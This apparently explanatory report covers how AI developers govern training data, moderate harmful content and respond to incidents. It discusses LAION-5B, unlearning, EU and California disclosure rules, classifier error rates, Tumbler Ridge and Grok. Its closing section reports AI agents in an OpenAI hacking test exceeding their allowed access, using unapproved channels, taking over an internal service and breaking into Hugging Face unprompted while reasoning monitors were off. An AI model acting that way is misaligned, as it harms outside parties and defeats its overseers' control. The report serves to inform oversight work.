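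The filters' mistakes matter for safety reviews because copies of public tests are widespread on the web, and a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. Microsoft removes pages that closely match known tests and blocks sites that commonly host them. It calls these methods "imperfect" and has written private tests as a backup.

Personal information is harder to filter. Software can easily spot a phone number or an email address, but a forum post can identify someone without naming him, for example by saying that the only pharmacist in a named village had a kidney transplant last March. OpenAI excludes websites that mainly collect personal information and filters the remaining data to reduce the amount of it, but does not promise to remove it all.

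### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.85 billion links to images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

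LAION's automated filters for unsafe content had missed these images. Thiel found many of them by comparing the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. This method spares people from looking at most of the pictures, but it can't find abuse images that no one has reported before. Many links had also stopped working by the time he checked, and he considered his count too low.

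Manual checking would almost certainly have failed. The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million, so a reviewer who looked at 10,000 random pictures would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one. The dataset needed better automated screening and help from the child-protection groups that maintain the fingerprints.

LAION took the dataset offline, then released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. It could not change the copies that other people had already downloaded, or the models trained on them.

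### Documentation

For each dataset, the team should record its source, permitted uses, known gaps and any changes. Software can fill in the size and dates, but someone has to write down why the team chose one health forum over another, or that an engineer had doubts about the data broker.

In 2022 Heger, Marquis and colleagues published interviews with 14 machine-learning practitioners at one large technology company. The researchers had them answer questions from Datasheets for Datasets, a standard documentation template. They found that existing documentation practices were largely ad hoc. Participants struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know, and often didn't see how the questions related to responsible AI. They wanted documentation that fitted their existing tools and was automated wherever possible.

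The study covered fourteen people at one company, which isn't enough to establish how the industry works, and it is now several years old. Since then, Microsoft has adopted company-wide templates for data summaries and revised them to meet new laws. Microsoft says a team of policy, legal and engineering staff periodically checks that its documents still comply.

In 2026 Microsoft also said it was "continuing to progress internal tooling to support data governance". This confirms that the tools are unfinished, but it doesn't show how close they are to completion or whether employees are doing the missing work by hand.

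### Access and permitted use

Microsoft says it has improved access management and automated scanning in its AI development work. Ordinary access control determines who can open a file, but controlling what an authorised person does with the data is much harder. An engineer might be allowed to use forum posts to fix a search tool but not to train a model, and access control would not prevent the second use.

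In 2021, privacy engineers in Meta's advertising business wrote that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, and so couldn't confidently promise not to use particular data for a particular purpose. Motherboard published the leaked document in April 2022. Meta replied that the document didn't describe its extensive privacy controls and was not evidence of breaking the law.

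Meta has since automated much of this. In 2024 and 2025 its engineers described a system that traces how data moves through the company (data lineage). It analyses code to find where data could go, and compares samples entering and leaving running programs to find where it actually went. Engineers review the results and discard irrelevant paths. Other software then attaches rules to the data and can block uses that break them.

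If it works as Meta describes, this system addresses much of the 2021 complaint. But Meta's description doesn't show how many paths the system misses. Lineage also begins only when data enters the company, so it could show that a model used the lab reports but not whether the patients had agreed.

### Deleting data after training

If a forum member asks a company to delete her post, the company first has to find every copy, which may include the original crawl, several filtered versions, a test set and backups. Good lineage records make this manageable. Without them, engineers have to search by hand and may miss copies.

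Deleting the file that contains a post has no effect on a model that has already learned from it. Training adjusts billions of numbers slightly in response to each batch of text, and each number reflects a vast amount of material. No single number stores the post, so the company can't simply find it in the model and erase it.

The surest solution is to retrain the model without the post, but no developer would retrain a frontier model every time a user asked. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. With 20 parts, one deletion requires retraining only a twentieth of the system. But 20 requests from random users would affect about 13 parts on average, and models that each learn from a fraction of the data tend to be weaker.

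Methods that use less computing power adjust the finished model so that it seems to forget. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested several of them and found that the models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After the researchers compressed the models, a routine way to reduce the computing resources needed to run them, the figure rose to 83%, because the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

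Companies can also block certain answers. In California, OpenAI offers to remove some personal information from ChatGPT's responses, according to its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. That may be enough for someone who wants the chatbot to stop giving out her address, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks OpenAI should never have trained on her data.

Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models. Regulators can require companies to delete models too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete users' photographs and the models it had built with them. A similar order would be far more expensive for a company whose main product is one large model.

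### How much of the work is manual

How manual data governance is depends on whether one counts documents or decisions. Document processing is overwhelmingly automated, so the broad claim that data governance is highly manual is wrong. If Microsoft crawls twice as many pages, its computers run longer, but its staff don't read twice as many.

Adding data sources creates more work for staff. Twice as many licensing deals mean roughly twice as many contracts to negotiate and check, and every unusual website may need its own extraction code. Staff also have to decide whether a doubtful source is worth the legal risk and approve the documentation.

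People also make some of the data. OpenAI hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work for GPT-6 Astra, and Microsoft commissioned test questions from experts. But AI does a growing share of this work too. Microsoft's internal models wrote reasoning to go with people's answers and graded other training examples.

The strongest evidence of manual work dates from 2021 to 2023, before much of the current automation. The evidence for automation is newer but comes mainly from companies describing their own systems. AI can now read a licence and compare it with a planned use, so tracing terms by hand is probably becoming less necessary. Even with very good software, a company would still want a lawyer to decide a disputed question of fair use, because the courts haven't settled the law and the company has to answer for the decision.

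### What the law requires companies to publish

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to publish documentation of their training data (California Legislature, 2024). The documentation must address 12 categories of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them.

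The bill's sponsor wanted consumers to be able to compare AI systems, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. OpenAI's statement covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs, so readers can't use it to compare even two OpenAI models. It says the data "may be protected by copyright" and contains "trillions of tokens" (a token is a short piece of text). The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the statement touches on every required category, while Anthropic's is more structured.

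The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to publish a summary for each general-purpose model by the time they put it on the EU market. The summary must follow a standard template that covers the model, the sources of its data and how that data was processed. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to REVERA's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models*. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on sale before August 2025.

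Developers seem to have treated the start of enforcement as the real deadline for publishing summaries of their training content. An exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). OpenAI dated the first version of its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July, three days before enforcement began. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it.

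The Commission's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book was in the data. Authors still have to prove that in court, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains.

### Three summaries compared

The table compares Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

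| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of summary | 12 August 2026, the day of the EU launch | 2 September 2026, the day before the EU launch | 2 July 2026, over seven months after the EU launch |
| Public datasets named | GitHub, Wikipedia, Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Crawler | Bingbot | GPTBot | Link to a list |
| Crawling period | February 2024 to December 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Only the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025 |
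| Websites crawled | Types of site, main languages and some country domains | Types of site | Educational, government, legal and research sites |
| Data partners named | None | None | None |
| Users' data | Consumer Copilot conversations, with the training stages that used them | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Data from Google products, such as Gemini chats |
| Removing illegal content | "Applicable laws and best practices" | Methods that "may" include fingerprints, keywords and classifiers | Safety filtering that "may" cover abuse material |

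The companies' clearest disclosure is that all three train on users' chats, subject to settings or consent rules that vary by company. But the template makes this easy to miss, because Microsoft and OpenAI both answer "no" when first asked whether they used interactions with the model itself, then "yes" when asked about their other products.

The owner of a health forum learns less from the summaries. She can search her server logs for visits from Bingbot or GPTBot, but she can't find her forum in any of them. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) found that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks about them. Most companies also didn't say which version of Common Crawl they had used, so she can't check the archive for her forum either. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used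 her book learns almost nothing.

Microsoft's summary is the most informative of the three about sources and chats, but some entries are odd. Microsoft says it trained the model only on text, then mentions images for "VLM-related tasks" (VLMs are models that handle both images and text). Somebody may have copied that line from another model's form. Asked whether it used personal data, Microsoft replies only that it follows the law. Its technical report, however, says Microsoft filtered the whole corpus for personal information.

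OpenAI gives a more useful answer about illegal content, but its dates for data collection are confusing. In its California statement, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018, while its EU summary lists a crawling period that starts in 2013, two years before the company was founded. The earliest pages presumably came from someone else's archive, but OpenAI does not say so.

Google's summary is the vaguest about sources. It is a single document covering a family from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so readers can't tell how the data differed between models.

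AI Accountability Lab gives OpenAI's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Google's a C+ and a C. It hasn't yet graded Microsoft's. It gives Pleias, a small French developer, top marks on both measures. Pleias trains on openly licensed and public-domain text, so it has much less to fear from naming its sources. Large developers face copyright lawsuits in which a detailed list could become evidence against them. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

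## How harmful content is detected and moderated

Filtering the training data makes a model less likely to produce harmful material, but it can't stop people from asking for it. After launch, developers rely on content moderation, which means detecting and acting on harmful prompts, outputs and accounts. Social networks developed most of the methods, and chatbot companies have adapted them.

### From a written policy to a banned account

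Suppose a user of the blood-test reader learns that her potassium is high and asks how much higher it would have to go to stop her heart. She may be a frightened kidney patient or a nursing student, or she may be thinking about suicide.

The company first needs a written policy for such messages. The policy might let the chatbot explain that very high potassium is an emergency, forbid any advice on raising it, and require the chatbot to give a crisis line if the user seems to be at risk. A cruder rule, such as "No self-harm content", would leave the kidney patient without an answer.

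People then label example messages under that policy. Several people often label the same message, because their disagreements show where the policy is unclear. Engineers use the labels to train a classifier, which gives every new message a score, say from 0 to 1. Someone must then choose the score above which the company acts. A low cut-off catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. The company might therefore show a crisis line at 0.5 and send the conversation to a reviewer only at 0.9.

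OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company responds when ChatGPT users seem to be planning violence. Trained staff read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If the investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police. Banned users can appeal.

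Images of child sexual abuse need less interpretation, so software can do more of the detection. OpenAI compares every uploaded image with the digital fingerprints of known abuse material. It also runs a classifier made by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, on uploaded and generated images to find new material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

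### How chats differ from posts

A chatbot company can act on harmful content before anyone sees it, whereas social network moderators decide whether to remove posts that other people may already have seen. The company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, check prompts and answers, and replace bad answers. Because its own model writes the answers, retraining the model may also fix a whole class of problems at once.

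Chats are also harder to moderate because most are unique, whereas one decision about a video can cover thousands of identical copies. OpenAI acknowledges that a message may look harmless until someone reads it alongside earlier ones, and in 2025 it admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Scanning whole conversations would help, but it takes more computing power and exposes more of people's private lives.

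A private chat has no bystanders who could report harmful content. The user can report it, but may not get an answer. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, talked to ChatGPT about suicide and eating disorders, and reported harmful answers through OpenAI's web form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 out of 20 reports (CCDH, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The test was small, and OpenAI may act on some reports without replying, but a user in real trouble would not have known whether it had.

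### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful messages are rare, which makes even a good classifier's flags unreliable. As an illustration, suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The share of its flags that are correct is

(0.0001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%.

At a billion messages a day, the classifier would correctly flag 95,000 messages and wrongly flag almost a million. If each reviewer handled 500 flags a day, spending a little under a minute on each, the company would need about 2,200 reviewers on duty every day, and more than 3,000 on staff if they worked five days a week. A billion messages a day is realistic, since ChatGPT was already receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025.

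Companies can reduce the load on human reviewers by having a slower, more capable model check flagged messages first. Under the table's assumptions, this second model passes on 95% of the harmful messages. The share of harmless messages it wrongly passes on is 5% in the middle column and 20% in the last.

| Per billion messages | Classifier alone | With a good second model | With a weaker second model |
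| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags that reach people | 1,094,900 | 140,245 | 290,230 |
| Flags that are correct | 9% | 64% | 31% |
| Reviewers on duty | 2,190 | 280 | 580 |
| Harmful messages missed | 5,000 | 9,750 | 9,750 |

A good second model cuts the number of reviewers needed by almost 90%, but nearly doubles the number of missed messages. A smaller reduction may be more realistic, because the harmless messages that reach the second model are the ones the first wrongly flagged. Both models could easily make the same mistake with a novelist's murder scene, for example.

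The harm from wrong flags depends on how the company responds to them. If the chatbot just answers more cautiously, a wrong flag does the user little harm, and it would happen about once in every thousand harmless messages. The company could therefore rely on the first classifier alone for this, but it could not reasonably ban people or call the police when ten out of eleven flags are wrong.

### The people who label and rate

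In January 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya to label text for a toxic-content detector that later became part of ChatGPT. The text included descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. The workers were employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, and took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour.

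Workers told *TIME* that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the figure at 70. All four workers *TIME* interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

Google also depends on contractors. In September 2025 the *Guardian* described raters at GlobalLogic, a supplier, who judged answers from Google's AI for accuracy and safety. General raters in the US started at $16 an hour. Some raters said they hadn't expected to see violent and sexual material, and that the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 or less. Google replied that the ratings were one of many measures of how well its systems work and didn't directly affect its models.

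That month *Wired* reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically.

These reports rest on fairly few interviews, and the Kenyan contracts are now almost five years old. Still, the reports show that an "automated" filter can depend on a great deal of earlier manual work by people outside the company. They also make it less clear that human review is safer, because reading this material can harm the reviewers, and a rater who has less than 15 minutes to check a medical answer outside her field isn't exercising much judgement.

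### What the EU figures show

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report on their moderation twice a year. These reports contain the best public figures on staffing, though mostly for social networks rather than chatbots.

The clearest cut in moderator numbers is at TikTok. It had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*) and 3,738 two years later, a fall of 41%. The later figure includes an increase of 64 over the latest six months. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% without human review.

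That leaves about 6 million removals that involved a person, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators surely do more than that, so they probably spend most of their time on appeals, quality checks and posts they leave up.

Meta is moving the same way. Drecksler (2026) put Meta's EU moderation staff at about 5,900 in August 2026, down from about 7,700 in March. Press reports summarised in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) suggest AI had replaced about half of human moderation on Facebook and Instagram by June, and Meta aimed to replace more than 90% by the end of the year.

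It is harder to find out how often the software is wrong. In the second half of 2025, TikTok said 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. If the same rate held in the next six months, TikTok would have wrongly removed more than 2 million uploads in the EU. Worldwide, it removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or nearly 5%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

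Appeals suggest more mistakes, but they give a biased picture because people mostly appeal when they think the platform is wrong. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users have appealed under the DSA. Users can also go to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about six social networks. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers complaints about both posts that platforms removed and posts they left up. The centre found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases, according to Glismann's *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (2026).

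None of these figures measures how much harmful content the software misses. In the illustration above, the classifier misses 5,000 harmful messages among almost a billion unflagged ones, or about 1 in 200,000. Random checks would rarely find one, as with the abuse images in LAION-5B. Companies can get a better estimate by sampling messages that scored just below the cut-off, but they will still miss harm that the classifier doesn't recognise at all.

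Chatbot developers publish less. Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026 update). The eightfold rise could mean better detection, more abuse or one large wave of fake accounts. OpenAI's figures are also hard to interpret because one piece of content can count as several actions and the company counts warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

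### AI moderators

In August 2023 OpenAI proposed using GPT-4, then its best model, as a moderator. Experts would write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 would read the policy and label the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts would ask GPT-4 to explain its labels and then clarify the policy. OpenAI said this could cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. GPT-4 labelled about as well as lightly trained people, but experienced moderators did better.

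The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to label thousands of new examples each time the policy changes. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models built for this purpose, which read a developer's own policy and explain their decisions. In OpenAI's hardest test, a model had to apply several policies to the same text and was scored correct only if it got all of them right. The larger model did so about 46% of the time.

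OpenAI also said that reasoning models were slow and expensive, and that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform them on complex risks. It therefore uses small classifiers to select content for its internal reasoning model, the two-stage arrangement in the table above. In some recent launches, such safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power.

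In 2025, Zefr, a company that checks online videos for advertisers, compared AI moderators with human reviewers. On a scale where 1 means catching every violation with no false alarms, the human reviewers scored 0.98 and the best model 0.91. The people cost about 40 times as much as the cheapest models. Zefr sells this kind of checking, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are far behind today's, so the gap has probably narrowed.

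Meta reports that in early tests its newer AI systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*. The fall in mistakes is hard to judge without knowing how many there were before. It makes sense to give AI repetitive reviews of graphic content and fast-changing problems such as drug sales, as Meta plans to do, according to RTÉ.

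In 2025, Fasching and Lelkes, of the University of Pennsylvania, tested seven AI moderation systems on more than a million invented sentences about 125 social groups. The systems often differed on whether the same sentence was hateful, and they differed more for some groups than for others. A company that switches to another model may therefore change what it moderates in practice even if its written policy stays the same.

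Average error rates can hide large differences between languages. A classifier that caught 95% of harmful messages in the languages that make up 97% of traffic, but only half in the others, would still catch almost 94% overall. There is some evidence of such gaps. In 2022 the consultancy BSR found that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and that it had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza.

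Human moderators don't automatically close the gap. In 2024 TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Under rules passed in July 2025, companies had to adopt the EU's standard reporting template, which includes accuracy by language. The European Commission says the common format makes platforms easier to compare, but each company still measures its own accuracy.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

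On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Six of them, including five children, died at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister how the company had handled a user's account. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but didn't contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

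About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but company leaders decided against it, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed in the law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a disagreement.

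British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. Survivors had already filed their own suits, which allege a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). These remain allegations. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that the company has refused to give the province the chat history, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning signs were.

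The classifier correctly flagged the account in this case, and people reviewed the flag. The main problem was the threshold for contacting the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made the threshold more flexible, because a user planning violence may not mention a target, a weapon and a time in the chat. Under the newer rules, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police.

OpenAI began refining those rules "several months" before the letter, apparently before the attack. If so, rechecking the accounts it had already banned for violence might have brought the attacker's account to police attention in time. The letter doesn't say whether OpenAI rechecked them. According to the letter, the attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed. The company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

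A lower threshold has drawbacks too. If one in a thousand people banned for violent messages went on to attack someone, referring them all would send the police to 999 other people for each attacker. Some of those visits would frighten people who were writing fiction or venting, and a few could end badly. Many people were angry about surveillance when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users to the police (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). OpenAI's narrow rule was partly a reasonable response to that concern, but it seems to have required too much evidence from a chat log, when the police could have combined a weaker warning with what they already knew.

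### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, so the true numbers could be quite different.

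No company could have a trained person read all these conversations promptly, so the model's own answer is the main safeguard. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians helped OpenAI improve its model's answers. They wrote good answers to difficult prompts, advised on how the model should respond and graded its responses. On a deliberately hard set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

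The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of the answers they graded. Guerdan and colleagues described this problem with AI graders. It doesn't make the clinicians' work less valuable, because their disagreements probably show which conversations most need careful thought. An automated grader would hide those disagreements behind a single score.

OpenAI doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. If its systems and human reviewers find signs of acute distress in a teenager, it may alert parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. Human review seems worthwhile here because a false alarm could expose a teenager's private thoughts to a parent who is part of the problem. Microsoft says its consumer chatbots also combine classifiers, parental controls and prepared responses to suicidal messages.

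### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. From a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or around 190 a minute. It estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

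On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images with Grok in replies. The following week, it said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened a formal investigation later that month.

Human reviewers could not have kept up, and removing an image afterwards would have done little for a woman whose colleagues had already seen it. The developer should have decided before launch that the tool must not undress real people, and built filters strict enough to enforce that decision. Microsoft made a comparable decision when it tightened MAI-Image-1's child-safety filter.

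X's 2026 risk assessment acknowledged that AI can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). This suggests that X still treats its chatbot's pictures as something users bring in from outside. A company that does so will direct its moderators to what users post when they should be checking what the chatbot generates.

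### Which work should stay manual

People still write the moderation policies at all these companies, and they should, because someone has to be accountable for decisions such as what a chatbot may tell a suicidal teenager. AI can help by finding contradictions in a policy and suggesting clearer wording. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) also leaves policy-writing to the company's experts, but expert approval does not guarantee a sound policy, as shown by the rules that let Meta's chatbots flirt with children.

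Software already makes most removals on large platforms, so content moderation is no longer mostly manual when measured by the number of decisions. More automation of bulk labelling and first reviews would be welcome, especially for graphic material, as long as the company checks the results in every language it serves. A few hundred examples labelled slowly by well-paid specialists are probably more useful for a modern model than many thousands labelled by exhausted contractors.

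People should still decide on referrals to the police, alerts to parents and appeals against bans. A mistake in these cases can change someone's life, and once software has removed the obvious false alarms, there are few enough for people to review properly. But adding a reviewer isn't enough, as Tumbler Ridge showed. The reviewer also needs time, a sensible threshold and a way to record disagreement when a senior colleague overrules her. When the threshold changes, someone should reopen the cases that fell just below the old one.

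Companies also need people to look for what the software misses, including in less common languages. This work is slow and often turns up nothing, which makes it easy to cut when removal figures look good. OpenAI will soon face more pressure to do this work for ChatGPT. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, the EU placed ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act's stricter rules for very large services in August 2026 and gave OpenAI four months to start assessing risks such as illegal content and harm to users' mental well-being.

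## Monitoring and incident response after release and inside the company

Companies use content moderation mostly to find users who break the rules, but they also have to catch failures that no user intended, such as a chatbot that misreads blood tests or an agent that attacks another company's computers.

### From an alert to a changed rule

OpenAI handles such failures under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it summarises in its Frontier Governance Framework. The complaint about the misread potassium result shows how the plan's steps work together.

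The first step is triage, in which someone decides whether the complaint counts as an AI safety incident, how serious it is and which teams need to know. One wrong digit might look like a chance error, but if three other users have reported the same problem with angled photographs, the feature probably has a fault.

A response team then tries to find out what caused the problem, how many people it affected and what harm it did. The team may need to contain the problem before understanding it. For example, it could switch off photograph uploads on the first afternoon and spend the next week working out which readings were wrong.

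Staff also check whether the company has to report the incident to anyone outside. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, so a single misread blood test wouldn't count.

The final step is a lasting fix, such as adding angled photographs to the tests. OpenAI commits to addressing root causes but holds a retrospective only "if needed", so the few people who handled a small incident may be the only ones who learn from it.

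Microsoft has written response playbooks for 13 topics, which its security, product and legal teams share. Staff rehearse them in drills and in tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imaginary incident. It's much easier to agree in advance who can switch off a product than to settle it during an incident.

### Microsoft's 11,000 submissions

The Microsoft Security Response Center investigates problems that outside researchers and others report. Microsoft says the center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and that more than 600 of them, roughly 5.5%, became full AI safety or security cases.

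Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 11,000 reports were about AI. The share was probably well above 5.5%, because the most common subjects included malicious use and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which would be unusual in reports about ordinary software.

In Microsoft's breakdown, about 40% of cases were classed as not a vulnerability, not a safety harm, or not reproducible. Another 21% involved information disclosure, and 13% involved harm from AI. Microsoft warns that the underlying data is noisy and that the figures show only rough proportions.

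Google tries to keep reports of security flaws separate from reports of harmful answers. Since October 2025 it has run a reward programme for security flaws in its AI products, and it asks people to report harmful answers through the product's own feedback tools.

Microsoft's response to a flaw in Copilot shows the whole process working. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without this being recorded in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft had a second set of logs that did record the activity. It searched more than 90 million entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and repaired the audit log. It has since used the same logging system to speed up other investigations.

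Software made that search possible, but Microsoft learned of the problem from outside users of a released product. A model that only employees can use gets far fewer such reports.

### Why internal models slip through

Most controls in a responsible-AI programme are tied to release. Teams must submit test results before a launch, and afterwards users complain and researchers look for flaws. A research model that the company never intends to sell may go through none of this.

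OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same gap, since it covers only some internal use.

Internal models can also be more dangerous than the versions customers use, because companies switch off the usual safeguards to test for dangerous abilities. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested its ordinary safeguards and found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during a hacking test.

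A test without those safeguards needs stronger containment and closer monitoring than a product does. In July 2026, OpenAI's test had weaker monitoring.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data. Nobody had told them to. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report from the same day.

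| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July problems did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
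| 4–7 July | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | Repaired the service and resumed testing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to the agents | Stopped the tests, made the connection on 20 July and told the public the next day |

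OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on 17 July shows that it was far from suspecting its own models. It realised they were involved a week after the break-in ended, once it had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning wasn't running on these tests. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated the model, according to The Next Web. A company's estimate of a model's abilities is a poor basis for deciding what to monitor, because it runs such tests when it doesn't know what the model can do.

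OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That result probably overstates how well they would detect a new incident, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this one.

The decision on 27 June reflected poor judgement, or rules that didn't tell on-call staff when to stop a test. Missing monitors can't explain it either, because an alert reached people two weeks before the break-in. They traced it to the right test and saw that agents were using an internal service to communicate and move through the network.

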